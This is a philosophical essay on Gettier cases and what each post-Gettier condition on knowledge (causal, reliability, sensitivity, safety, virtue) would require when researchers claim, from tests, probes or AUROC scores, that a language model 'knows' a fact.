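# Gettier Cases and the Attribution of Knowledge to Language Models

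## Gettier cases and the tests used to say that a model knows

A Gettier case is a situation in which a person has good reasons for a true belief but is right only by accident. Most philosophers deny that such a belief is knowledge. The cases are named after Edmund Gettier, who published two of them in 1963 as objections to a standard definition of knowledge. The same problem arises with large language models. Researchers often write that a model "knows" a fact because it answers a question correctly or because a classifier can recover the fact from the model's internal activity. Either result can come from something that is merely correlated with the truth.

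### Justified true belief, the ten coins and the sheep

Gettier attacked the definition that a subject S knows a proposition p if and only if p is true, S believes p, and S is justified in believing p. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, William tosses a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails. If it does, his belief was true, but he did not know that the coin would land tails.

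In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued that the three conditions together are not enough for knowledge. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, since good evidence sometimes misleads. He also assumed that if S is justified in believing P, deduces Q from P and accepts Q for that reason, then S is justified in believing Q.

In Gettier's better-known case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket, and he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither of these things. His belief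 is therefore true, and by Gettier's two assumptions it is justified. But all his evidence concerns Jones, and the belief is true because of facts about Smith.

In a shorter case, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* credits to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, you look into a field, see what looks exactly like a sheep, and believe that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a dog in disguise, but a real sheep is standing out of sight behind a hill. *The Gettier Literature* (2007), a Harvard course handout, gives a version in which the viewer infers "There is a sheep in the field", which is true, from "That animal in the field is a sheep", which is false.

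### Zagzebski's recipe

Zagzebski (1994) argued in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* that a stricter account of justification would not eliminate these cases, and gave a recipe for producing new ones against almost any account. The recipe starts with a belief that has enough justification for knowledge but is false through bad luck. It then changes the story so that the belief is true through good luck unrelated to the justification.

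In one of Zagzebski's examples, Mary looks into a dim living room and thinks she sees her husband in his usual chair, where she has seen him many times before. The man is her husband's brother, who she has strong reason to believe is in Australia. Her belief that her husband is sitting in the living room is false. If her husband were sitting across the room, out of her sight, her belief would be true, and her reasons for it would be just as good as before.

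J stands here for whatever is supposed to turn true belief into knowledge, such as good evidence, a reliable method or faculties in working order. If a belief can have J and still be false, someone can construct a Gettier case by describing such a belief and then changing a fact outside J to make it true. Preventing this requires a J that guarantees truth. Few philosophers have been willing to demand that, because it would disqualify most of what people ordinarily count as good evidence.

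Zagzebski's medical case is the closest to what can go wrong in tests of language models. A doctor finds that a patient has all the symptoms of virus X and very high levels of antibodies against it. All of her evidence is true, and she makes no false step in her reasoning. But an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies are high because of a quirk in the patient's biochemistry. By coincidence, the patient has also just caught virus X, too recently for it to have had any effect. The doctor's diagnosis of virus X is therefore correct, but she based it on signs that almost always accompany the virus and that, in this patient, the virus didn't cause.

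*Gettier Cases and Gettier-Style Epistemic Luck* (2015) argues that following the recipe is neither necessary nor sufficient for making a Gettier case. This objection matters more to someone who wants a definition than to someone testing a model, who mostly needs a way to find cases where the usual sign of truth doesn't match the truth.

### What happens inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In the standard design, as *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes it, the model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. At this stage the vector for "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or money. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens, giving more weight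 to the more relevant ones. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(next token | token 1, token 2, …, token n)

For the input "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability might fall on "Paris". To write a longer text, the model picks a token, adds it to the input and runs again.

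Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its numerical weights so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. This objective rewards truth only so far as truth makes some continuations more likely than others. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. How a model was trained doesn't settle what it can do, so the finished system has to be tested. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding from the training objective that a model only predicts tokens.

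### Behavioural tests, probes and AUROC

A behavioural test examines only a model's outputs. The researcher grades the model's answers to questions, or compares the probabilities it gives to a correct and an incorrect continuation. For instance, a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", even though the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner point out that models can pass such tests for the wrong reasons. The test questions may have been in the training text, or some superficial pattern may happen to correlate with the correct answers.

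A probe looks inside. It is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and estimates whether the model's input has some property, such as being a true statement. The researcher has to choose where to look, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) follows common practice in taking the hidden state at the final token, because attention has by then gathered information from the whole input. The simplest probe is a logistic regression:

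score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The researcher fits w and b on statements already labelled true or false and then scores new ones. If the new scores are accurate, w gives a truth direction, along which the hidden states of true and false statements separate. The probe reads the hidden state without changing it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), which uses probes of this kind to tell real names from made-up ones, notes that they show which layers carry a distinction but not whether it drives the model's behaviour.

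Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones get 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scoring gives about 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means that every false statement scores above every true one, so the probe separates the two groups completely but with the scores reversed.

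AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas accuracy also depends on the threshold between "true" and "false". In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes for false answers reach an AUROC of at least 0.998 on an artificial benchmark, with accuracies between 0.975 and 0.992 at a threshold of 0.5. But neither measure identifies the feature the probe uses to separate true answers from false ones, so researchers often fit a probe on one set of questions and test it on others. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), for example, fits a probe on the trivia collection TriviaQA and tests it on two other sets.

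### Two accidents behind the word "knows"

Many authors say that a model "knows" something when it scores well on a test. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), for example, uses the verb "know" in its title. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared such claims with philosophers' definitions and found inconsistencies and gaps in how the field thinks about knowledge.

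The word "knows" can cover several different situations. In an invented example, a researcher tests whether a model knows capital cities by asking about France, Japan and Egypt, and the model answers all three questions correctly. The researcher also fits a probe to separate true statements ("Paris is the capital of France") from false ones ("Lyon is the capital of France"), and it gets an AUROC of 1. But each of the three capitals is also its country's largest and most famous city. At least four different situations would produce these results, and they differ only in the results for other countries.

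| | The probe's reading tracks the model's state | The probe's reading does not track the model's state |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's state tracks the fact** | The model has stored each country's capital, and the probe reads what it has stored. For Australia, both favour Canberra. | The model has stored each country's capital, but the probe reads how famous a city is. For Australia, the model favours Canberra and the probe favours Sydney. |
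| **The model's state does not track the fact** | The model's state marks each country's largest city, and the probe reads that mark. For Australia, both favour Sydney. | The model's state marks the largest city, and the probe reads fame. For Brazil, the model favours São Paulo, the probe favours Rio de Janeiro, and the capital is Brasília. |

In the bottom row, the model's state is correct for France only by accident, because what produced it does not track which city is the capital. In the right-hand column, the accident is in the test. The probe gives correct verdicts on the countries tried because it reads something that happened to accompany truth there. The results in all four cells could naturally be summarized as "the model knows the capitals", but only those in the top left cell justify that summary.

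In the top right cell, the summary is true, because the model does have the capitals. But the researcher's evidence came from the fame of the cities, so the researcher is in much the same position as Smith with his coins, with a justified true belief about the model but not knowledge. In the bottom left cell, the probe works correctly, and the mistake is to take a correct state for knowledge. Some philosophers would call this state knowledge in a weak sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the answer may simply be the number who say "Vienna", whatever their reasons. In that sense, a model with the largest-city rule knows that Paris is the capital of France. This usage is harmless as long as nobody then expects the model to answer "Canberra" for Australia. In the bottom right cell, both accidents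 are present, so a researcher who repairs only the probe still has a model that fails on Brazil.

A model can also pass a behavioural test because of an accident in the test itself. If the correct option in a multiple-choice quiz on capitals is always the longest, a model can score full marks by picking the longest option, whatever it has stored about capitals.

Both worries have appeared in the literature in some form. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) raises the one about the model. It uses Gettier's cases to describe models that act correctly but give a wrong explanation, and denies that such success is knowledge. However, a wrong explanation is weak evidence of luck unless it reports what actually produced the action. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, raise a worry about the tests. They argue that even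 if models have degrees of confidence, the techniques used to measure them may not track the truth, so the resulting claims could be generally false. A test that is right by accident is harder to notice than one that is generally wrong, because its results are correct on the cases tried.

### Why a lucky pass matters

People test a model to predict what it will do next. A correct answer gives some reason to expect another on a similar question if it depends on the fact, but not if it was lucky. The forum post *Right for the Wrong Reasons* describes a fencer who predicts a win, loses fourteen touches in a row, and then wins because the opponent is disqualified for brutality. The prediction came true but would be a poor guide to the fencer's next bout. The largest-city rule is a milder case. It works for many countries, so it will keep producing correct answers as long as the questions come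 from the same mix, but the score doesn't show where the rule stops working.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) describes an experiment in which lucky answers can be counted. The model gets a small table of candidates with one decisive field missing. The instructions say that missing means unknown and allow one lookup that would fill the gap. Each puzzle has two hidden completions that look identical to the model, one that makes the tempting answer right and one that makes it wrong. In 64 cases that called for the lookup, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B gave a definite answer without adequate evidence 21 times. Eleven of those answers were right and ten were wrong.

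The model's accuracy was therefore 54 out of 64, or 84 percent, although only 43 of its answers had support. The same answers would have scored 67 percent if the other 21 puzzles had all had the unfavourable completion, and 100 percent if they had all had the favourable one. When an automatic rule then forced a lookup wherever evidence was missing, all ten wrong answers became correct and the eleven lucky ones did not change.

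The figures do not show how common the fault is elsewhere, because the puzzles are artificial and another model, Gemma 4, made the lookup all 512 times in a separate experiment. The lucky answers are also more like William's coin than Smith's, since the model had been told that it lacked the evidence. A true Gettier case would be harder to detect, because the support would look adequate.

Decisions about trust rest on the same kind of prediction. A company that lets a model answer customers without review is relying on it to handle questions that nobody has tested. A company that uses a probe to flag false answers is relying on the probe in the same way. If the probe tracks how well known a claim is rather than whether it is true, it will pass famous falsehoods and flag obscure truths, and a perfect AUROC on France, Japan and Egypt would not have revealed the problem.

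## What philosophers added to true belief, and what each condition asks of a model

After Gettier, philosophers looked for a condition that would exclude beliefs that are true by accident. Some added it to justification, and others replaced justification with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no resulting definition has won wide acceptance. The proposals are still useful for testing models because each identifies a different way of being right by accident and so requires a different measurement. All of them assume that the subject has a belief. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs, but a model's answer can stand in for one when we only want to work out what a condition would require.

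### A model that names the most mentioned city

Suppose a model has learned nothing about governments. When asked for a country's capital, it names the city that its training text mentions most often with that country. The table covers ten countries, with real capitals and largest cities but invented figures. Each figure is the number of times a city is named in every 100 city mentions alongside that country.

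| Country | Most mentioned city | Runner-up | Capital | Is the capital the largest city? | Is the model right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris, 71 | Lyon, 6 | Paris | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Tokyo, 58 | Kyoto, 14 | Tokyo | Yes | Yes |
| Egypt | Cairo, 63 | Alexandria, 12 | Cairo | Yes | Yes |
| Peru | Lima, 49 | Cusco, 27 | Lima | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Nairobi, 66 | Mombasa, 17 | Nairobi | Yes | Yes |
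| Spain | Madrid, 38 | Barcelona, 37 | Madrid | Yes | Yes |
| China | Beijing, 44 | Shanghai, 33 | Beijing | No | Yes |
| Australia | Sydney, 46 | Melbourne, 28 | Canberra | No | No |
| Brazil | Rio de Janeiro, 41 | São Paulo, 36 | Brasília | No | No |
| Turkey | Istanbul, 69 | Ankara, 15 | Ankara | No | No |

The answer "Paris" is true, but most people would be reluctant to say that this model knows it. Under some of the conditions philosophers have added to true belief, the model would count as knowing it, and under others it would not.

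### No false lemmas

Michael Clark proposed one of the first repairs in December 1963, within months of Gettier's paper. Under his condition, knowledge cannot rest on a false lemma, which is an intermediate step in an argument. If S infers p from q₁, …, qₙ, then S knows p only if q₁, …, qₙ are all true, and so is whatever supports them. Smith's belief about the ten coins therefore doesn't count as knowledge, because he infers it from the false claim that Jones will get the job.

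The condition turned out to be too weak. In a variant by Richard Feldman, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith reasons from the true belief that the company president told him Jones will get the job. He never believes that Jones will get it, yet he reaches the same luckily true conclusion. Other cases seem to involve no inference. If seeing is not inferring, the person who mistakes the disguised dog for a sheep has no lemma that could be false.

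The requirement that a belief rest on no falsehoods is also too strong. In a case by Keith Lehrer, Smith believes that someone in his office owns a Ford, because he thinks that Jones and Brown both work there and both own one. He is wrong about Brown's car, but because he is right about Jones, he surely still knows that someone in the office owns a Ford. Later versions therefore prohibit only falsehoods that are essential to the belief's support, which leaves open how much support must remain without the falsehood.

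To apply this to a model, a researcher has to list the steps that the answer depends on and decide whether each is true. With the capital-city model, it isn't clear that there are any steps. If "Paris" comes from bare association, there is no step that could be false, and the answer passes. If the computation contains something equivalent to "the most mentioned city is always the capital", that step is false, and the answer fails. If the step is instead "the most mentioned city is usually the capital", it is true, and the answer passes. All three models would give the same ten answers, so no quiz on capitals could distinguish them.

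### The causal condition and the fake barns

Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, drew a different diagnosis from Gettier's second case. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or his friend Brown is in Barcelona, a town he picks at random. Jones has no Ford, but by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. Goldman pointed out that Brown's presence in Barcelona, which makes Smith's belief true, played no part in causing Smith to believe it. If Smith had read a letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark, he would have known.

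Goldman proposed that, for empirical knowledge, S knows p if and only if the fact that p is causally connected in an appropriate way with S's believing p. The fact may cause the belief, as when a volcanic eruption leaves lava and someone who finds the lava infers the eruption. The fact and the belief may also have a common cause. If a friend tells you on Sunday that she will go downtown on Monday, and does, her intention causes both the trip and your belief that she would go.

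A causal chain alone is not enough for knowledge. In another of Goldman's examples, a reporter observes an event and writes it up, but a misprint adds a "not" that reverses the meaning of the printed report. A careless reader misses it and so believes the truth. The event did cause the belief, but the reader doesn't know that it happened. Goldman therefore required anyone who relies on inference to reconstruct the important links of the chain correctly. He did not require this of memory, since a person can know that Lincoln was born in 1809 long after forgetting where she read it.

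The capital-city model probably meets the bare causal requirement. Because Paris is the capital, newspapers report what ministers and courts do there, and those reports are among the mentions that the model counts. Suppose they make up 20 of the 71. Without them Paris would still lead Lyon by 51 mentions to 6, but the fact that Paris is the capital is still a cause of the answer by the standard Goldman applies to a parallel case in a footnote. When someone slides a fifth leg under a table that already stands on four, the new leg also becomes a cause of the table's staying up. The demand for a correct reconstruction is harder to meet, since the model does not distinguish a report on parliament from a football result. The verdict then depends on whether training is more like inference or more like memory.

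To test this condition in a model, researchers could trace the answer to its sources by deleting the texts that state or reflect the fact, retraining the model and checking whether the answer changes. But as the table leg shows, even if the answer stays the same, the deleted texts may have been among the causes of the original answer.

The causal condition also exposes a kind of luck that a model with a fixed training date could easily have. In a case by John Turk Saunders and Narayan Champawat, a reliable friend tells Smith that Jones has always owned a Ford. Jones sold it today, but an hour later he won another in a raffle. Smith's belief that Jones owns a Ford is true only because of the raffle, which played no part in causing the belief. A model would be in Smith's position if it named a minister who had lost office after the training date and then regained it, and a benchmark would mark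 its answer correct.

Goldman himself published the case that defeated the causal theory, though the philosopher Carl Ginet had thought of it first. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman, 1976), Henry is driving through the country and pointing things out to his son. He sees a barn in good light and calls it a barn. Unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road, but he happens to be looking at a real one. The barn causes his belief through ordinary eyesight, so the belief meets the causal condition, but many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn.

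Goldman concluded that a knower must be able to tell the actual situation from any relevant alternative in which the belief is false. If Sam correctly identifies Judy in the street but would have mistaken her twin Trudy for her, he doesn't know that the woman is Judy. Goldman left open which alternatives are relevant. Façades in Henry's district seem to matter, but it is less clear whether façades in Sweden do. Goldman was attracted to the view that the meaning of "know" does not settle this, and that the answer depends partly on what the person using the word has in mind.

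A model that searches the web could be in Henry's position. Suppose it reads the only genuine page about a product, and every other page is a forgery that it would have believed. Its answer is correct, and the genuine page caused it. To find out how lucky the model was, a tester would have to give it the forged pages.

### Reliability and the generality problem

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979), the emphasis moves from the individual causal chain to the kind of process that produced the belief. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization produce many errors, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truths. Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produces it, where

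reliability of a process = true beliefs it produces ÷ all beliefs it produces

He deliberately left it vague whether to count only actual beliefs or also beliefs the process would produce in realistic possible situations. For reasoning, he used a conditional version that measures the share of true conclusions among those drawn from true premises, since good reasoning from false premises can't be expected to reach the truth. A test of a model that summarizes documents would need the same adjustment.

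Other versions require reliability instead of justification. They exclude William's guess about the coin, but they do not require the knower to be able to defend the belief. Fred Dretske welcomed the lack of that requirement because he wanted to allow that a frog or a dog can know things. A model that cannot explain its answers could also have knowledge on these versions. But requiring reliability does not exclude Gettier cases. Henry's eyesight is reliable, and so is the eyesight of Mary, who mistook her brother-in-law for her husband.

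The measurement looks easy, since it is just a score on a set of questions. The table shows why it isn't. The model's process is the same in every row, but its reliability depends on how one describes the process:

- Naming capitals for all ten countries: 7 out of 10, or 70 percent.
- Naming capitals for countries whose largest city is the capital: 6 out of 6, or 100 percent.
- Naming capitals for the remaining countries: 1 out of 4, or 25 percent.

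The answer "Paris" belongs to both groups, so the process that produced it is mediocre under one description and perfect under the other.

Philosophers call this the generality problem. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) illustrates it with a woman who looks out of her window and sees a maple tree. The sequence of events in her eyes and brain happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only types of process have success rates, and this sequence belongs to any number of types, including seeing, identifying trees, judging by the shape of a leaf, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, a transparent window). These types vary widely in reliability. Conee and Feldman hold that a solution must choose the relevant type by a principle and give defensible verdicts, without tacitly judging the quality of the evidence. They conclude that the prospects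 for a solution are "worse than bleak".

Goldman, who had seen the difficulty, suggested that the relevant types might have to be neutral about content, so that "believing whatever the Pope asserts" would not count as a type. Applied strictly to the model, this would rule out even "naming capitals". The type would be something like "answering with the name most often mentioned alongside the subject", and we could learn little from the ten countries about how that works for inventors or chemical elements. Another option is to sort answers by the mechanism inside the model that produced them. William Alston proposed something similar for people, sorting beliefs by the natural kind of psychological process that produced them. Conee and Feldman reply that one act of seeing belongs to several natural kinds at once, such as electrochemical, perceptual and visual processes. A model's answer likewise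 belongs to several kinds of computation.

Someone about to use a model can choose the class of questions more practically by following Alston, who defined a reliable process as one that would yield mostly truths in the sorts of situation we typically encounter. If half of all users ask about France and the rest ask equally often about the other nine countries, the model will be right 83 percent of the time. That figure is useful to the company that runs the service, but it would change if the users changed, and it doesn't settle whether the answer about France is knowledge. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still counts reliabilism among the leading theories of justification, despite well-known problems. Benchmark scores have the generality problem too, so their designers should at least say which class of questions each score covers.

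### Sensitivity

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge has to track the truth. A belief is sensitive if the subject would not hold it if it were false:

not-p □→ S does not believe p

The arrow with a box means "if the first were the case, the second would be". On the usual reading, one considers the possible situations in which p is false, picks those most like the actual situation, and checks whether S still believes p there. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a case that illustrates this well. Thirsty travellers see a mirage, take it for water, and find real water under a rock when they reach the spot. If the water hadn't been there, they would still have seen the mirage and believed there was water.

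The French answer fails this condition. The most similar situation in which Paris is not the capital is perhaps one where the government recently moved to Lyon and little else changed. Paris would still have far more mentions, and the model would still say "Paris". If Lyon had been the capital since the Middle Ages, the counts might have been different, but that situation is much further from the actual one. Australia also shows that the seat of government need not be the most mentioned city.

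To measure sensitivity, researchers need to see how a model answers when the fact is false. They can simulate this by training a model on text that puts the French government in Lyon but leaves other mentions of Paris unchanged. It is easier to tell the model in the prompt that the capital has moved, but that tests whether it uses new information, which it could do perfectly even if its original answer had been luck.

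A researcher's opinion of a model can also be insensitive. If the opinion is based only on questions about France, Japan and Egypt, the researcher would have the same opinion of a model that merely counted mentions. One question about Turkey would make the opinion more sensitive.

Most philosophers now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge, mainly because of what it implies about sceptical possibilities. George can see his hands, and if he had lost them he would not believe that he had hands, so that belief is sensitive. But his belief that he isn't a handless victim of a demon's deception is not sensitive, because he would still hold it if he were one. Under this requirement, George knows he has hands but doesn't know that he isn't such a victim, a combination Keith DeRose called abominable.

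Saul Kripke found another odd result of the sensitivity condition, which is that Henry could know that he sees a red barn without knowing that he sees a barn. Suppose that the fake barns are always green and the real ones red. If the thing in front of Henry were not a red barn, it would be green or absent, and he wouldn't believe that he saw a red barn. That belief would therefore be sensitive, but his belief that he sees a barn would not, because a green façade would have fooled him.

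The same trick works on the table, using the claim that Madrid is both the capital of Spain and its most mentioned city. Madrid leads Barcelona by a single mention, so the claim would most easily have been false if Barcelona had overtaken it. The model would then not have named Madrid. It is therefore sensitive to the combined claim, but not to the claim that Madrid is the capital. These results make sensitivity a poor definition of knowledge. They matter less to a tester, who can choose simple claims and ordinary ways for them to be false.

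### Safety, and why it has to be about methods

In 1999 Ernest Sosa proposed to turn the condition around. In place of "if p were false, S would not believe it", he required

S believes p □→ p

The two formulas would be equivalent in ordinary logic, but Sosa held that conditionals about what would have been the case do not reverse in this way. On some standard theories of such conditionals, every true belief would automatically satisfy Sosa's formula. He meant the stronger condition that p is true in all nearby possible situations in which S believes p. By this standard, George's belief that no demon is deceiving him is safe, as long as there are no demons in nearby possible situations. Henry's belief about the barn is unsafe, because he could easily have been looking at a façade. Duncan Pritchard has described the underlying idea in terms of risk, so that a belief is not knowledge if the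 risk of forming a false one was too high.

Juan Comesaña's counterexample to safety is set at a Halloween party. Judy gives every guest the right directions, but the host has told her that if she sees a man named Michael, the party will move. One guest almost wore a realistic Michael costume but chose another. Comesaña thinks this guest knows where the party is, although he could easily have believed something false. A defender of safety can reply that the scenario in which he wears the Michael costume is not near enough to count, but must then explain how near a scenario has to be.

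The definition has a more basic problem when applied to the model. There was no real chance of the French government moving this year, so Paris is the capital in every nearby situation. The model's belief that Paris is the capital is therefore true in every nearby situation where the model holds it. The answer would count as safe even if the model had picked the name at random.

Mathematics is the extreme case, because a mathematical truth could not have been false. Goldman imagines a man, Nelson, who believes a complicated theorem because of utterly confused reasoning. Nelson could not have believed the theorem falsely, so his belief satisfies safety. It also satisfies sensitivity, because on the standard reading a conditional that starts from an impossibility is trivially true. The causal condition doesn't help either, because Goldman restricted it to empirical facts and most philosophers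 doubt that numbers cause anything.

A well-known trick with fractions shows what has gone wrong. Someone simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. The result could not have been false, but the method could easily have led to a false one. The same person would simplify 12/24 by crossing out the twos and get 1/4 again, when the answer is 1/2. To register this kind of luck, safety has to cover other beliefs that the same method would produce, including beliefs in different propositions. If M is the method and N is a set of nearby cases,

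error of M over N = false answers that M gives in N ÷ all answers that M gives in N

and the belief is safe if this error is zero or close to it. For a model that does arithmetic, the corresponding test is to change the numbers.

Stated this way, safety is close to reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, which covers all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, which covers only situations linked to the one in question. Safety is the local kind, so someone has to choose N, and this gives safety its own version of the generality problem.

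### Four meanings of "nearby"

For a person, a nearby case is one that could easily have happened, such as glancing elsewhere or taking a different road. For a language model, at least four things could easily have been different. The user might have worded the question differently. The model might have drawn a different answer from the same probabilities, since many systems choose words partly at random. The user might have asked a neighbouring question, such as one about another country. Or the developer might have trained the model on slightly different text, or on the same text in another order.

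Suppose that the capital-city model normally gives the most mentioned city, but that its operator can also set it to pick a city at random, with each city's chance proportional to its mentions. Suppose too that each city's share of mentions varies by two or three percentage points from one training run to the next.

| What varies | "Paris" for France | "Madrid" for Spain |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the question | Safe: the count ignores the wording | Safe, for the same reason |
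| The sample, with random drawing | Unsafe: 29 draws in 100 give another city | Unsafe: 62 draws in 100 give another city |
| The country | Unsafe: 3 of the other 9 answers are wrong | Unsafe: 3 of the other 9 answers are wrong |
| The training run | Safe: the lead is 65 points | Unsafe: the lead is 1 point |

The French answer is safe on two of these readings and unsafe on the other two. The Spanish answer is also true and comes from the same rule, but it is safe on only one. A report that a model's knowledge is "robust" could therefore be true on one reading and false on another. Rewording the question about France a thousand times would not reveal that the rule fails for Australia.

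Which readings are legitimate is debatable. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, a survey of his work, Sosa came to reject safety as a general requirement but kept a restricted form, in which the subject uses the same skill in a similar condition and a similar situation. Under that restriction, a new training run seems irrelevant because it produces another model, perhaps with another skill. Similarly, when we ask whether Henry knows, we don't normally ask whether his brother would have seen the barn. But other runs are the relevant cases for a developer who wants to know whether a training method can be trusted.

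Neighbouring questions are the most informative for the capital-city model, since only they show that its rule differs from the facts. But they also leave the most room for choice, because we have to decide which questions count as neighbouring. The model may look perfect if the neighbours of France are Spain and the rest of western Europe, but not if they include Australia. Goldman's question about the façades in Sweden raises the same problem, and we cannot resolve it from the table.

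### True belief through ability

The conditions so far concern the steps behind a belief, its causes, or what would happen in other cases. Sosa, Zagzebski and John Greco also ask why the belief is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* surveys their view that to know is to believe the truth because of one's own intellectual ability.

Sosa explains this with an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target and adroit if it shows skill. It is apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. Suppose that a skilful shot is blown off course by one gust of wind and blown back by another. It is accurate and adroit, but the hit is due to the wind, so the shot is not apt. Sosa defines knowledge as apt belief:

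S knows p if and only if S's belief in p is true because S formed it competently

Gettier cases look like the arrow in the wind. Smith reasons well and reaches the truth, but his reasoning doesn't explain why he reached it. Similarly, Zagzebski's Mary sees well, but her eyesight doesn't explain why she is right that her husband is in the room. Critics object that the whole definition depends on the word "because" and that nobody has explained it well enough.

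Supporters of this view disagree about fake barns. Henry seems to be right about the barn because his eyesight is good, so his belief looks apt. Pritchard considers this a counterexample because he finds it obvious that Henry doesn't know. Some defenders reply that Henry loses the ability to recognize barns when he enters the district, or that he keeps the ability but owes his success more to luck. Sosa accepts that Henry's belief is apt. In 2007 he granted Henry basic knowledge but not the higher kind, which involves a well-founded view of one's own reliability, and by 2021 he granted him both. Experiments give Sosa some support, because non-philosophers overwhelmingly say that people in such cases do know. Fake barns are therefore weaker evidence against a theory than the older literature suggests.

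For the capital-city model, the verdict depends on whether counting mentions is an ability. Sosa describes a competence as a disposition, based in the subject, that makes success highly likely under suitably normal conditions. He adds that what a society values in a performance helps to settle which conditions count as normal. People who ask about capitals generally want a method that works for any country. By that standard, a method that fails for three countries in ten is hardly a competence, and "Paris" is true mainly because the method happens to work for France. If people only cared about countries whose largest city is the capital, the same answer could count as apt. The generality problem remains, but on Sosa's account society helps to settle it.

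This condition is the hardest to test. A second model might have stored the fact about Paris and also have the habit of counting mentions. Either would lead it to say "Paris", and its score on the ten countries might not show which one did. Researchers would have to find both mechanisms, switch each off separately and see what the model answers. If it still says "Paris" both times, either mechanism would have been enough, and it is not clear that the answer is true because of the stored fact.

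### Williamson and Sartwell

The disagreement over France is typical. The answer meets the bare causal condition but fails sensitivity, and whether it meets most of the other conditions depends on how one describes the model or its neighbours. Timothy Williamson thinks it was a mistake to look for a definition of knowledge. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he treats knowledge as a basic mental state and argues that philosophers should use it to explain evidence and justification, rather than try to define knowledge in terms of them. On his account, a person's evidence is exactly what the person knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that no very direct argument supports this approach, and that the case for it rests on how much it explains.

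Williamson still accepts that knowledge must be safe, but denies that anyone can always tell whether a belief is safe without already having a view on whether it is knowledge. If that is right, no formula will pick the correct row of the table of nearby cases, and a tester who picks one has already made a judgement about what the model should know. The conditions could still serve as partial tests, since a model that fails a genuine requirement for knowledge doesn't know, even though passing isn't enough to show that it does.

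Crispin Sartwell took the opposite position in two papers of the early 1990s, arguing that knowledge is simply true belief. He accepted that knowledge is the goal of inquiry, but argued that justification matters because it leads to truth, and that a means to a goal is not part of the goal. His view goes further than allowing a weak sense of "know", because he recognized no stronger sense. The usual objection is that a lucky guess, such as William's about the coin, would then count as knowledge.

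On Sartwell's view, the capital-city model knows seven capitals if its answers express beliefs, and there is no further question about whether it knows them properly. But the model's method would still matter to anyone who wanted to ask it about an eleventh country. Edward Craig suggested in 1990 that people need the concept of knowledge to pick out reliable informants, which would explain why they might build a concern with method into the concept itself. That would also give a tester a reason to choose nearby cases based on what users are going to ask next.

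## Whether language models can know: philosophers' positions and survey results

Craig suggested that people need the concept of knowledge to pick out reliable informants. If so, it matters whether a language model can be one. Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that present models can't. He holds that they have no beliefs. He also holds that their answers, even when mostly true, are unsafe, so someone who simply trusts a model doesn't gain knowledge from it. These two claims need separate arguments, since people can learn the temperature from a thermometer even though it has no beliefs.

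### Whether a model can believe anything

Pritchard approaches belief through trust. Trusting a parachute is just relying on it to open, but trusting a person takes more than reliance. A client can rely on a careless tax adviser whose boss audits the work, for example, without trusting the adviser. For informants, Pritchard proposes the minimal extra condition that they present what they believe to be true. A liar who tells the truth by mistake fails this condition. So does the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's fictional creationist, who teaches evolution accurately because that is her job. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but Pritchard thinks they would feel betrayed if they learned what she believes.

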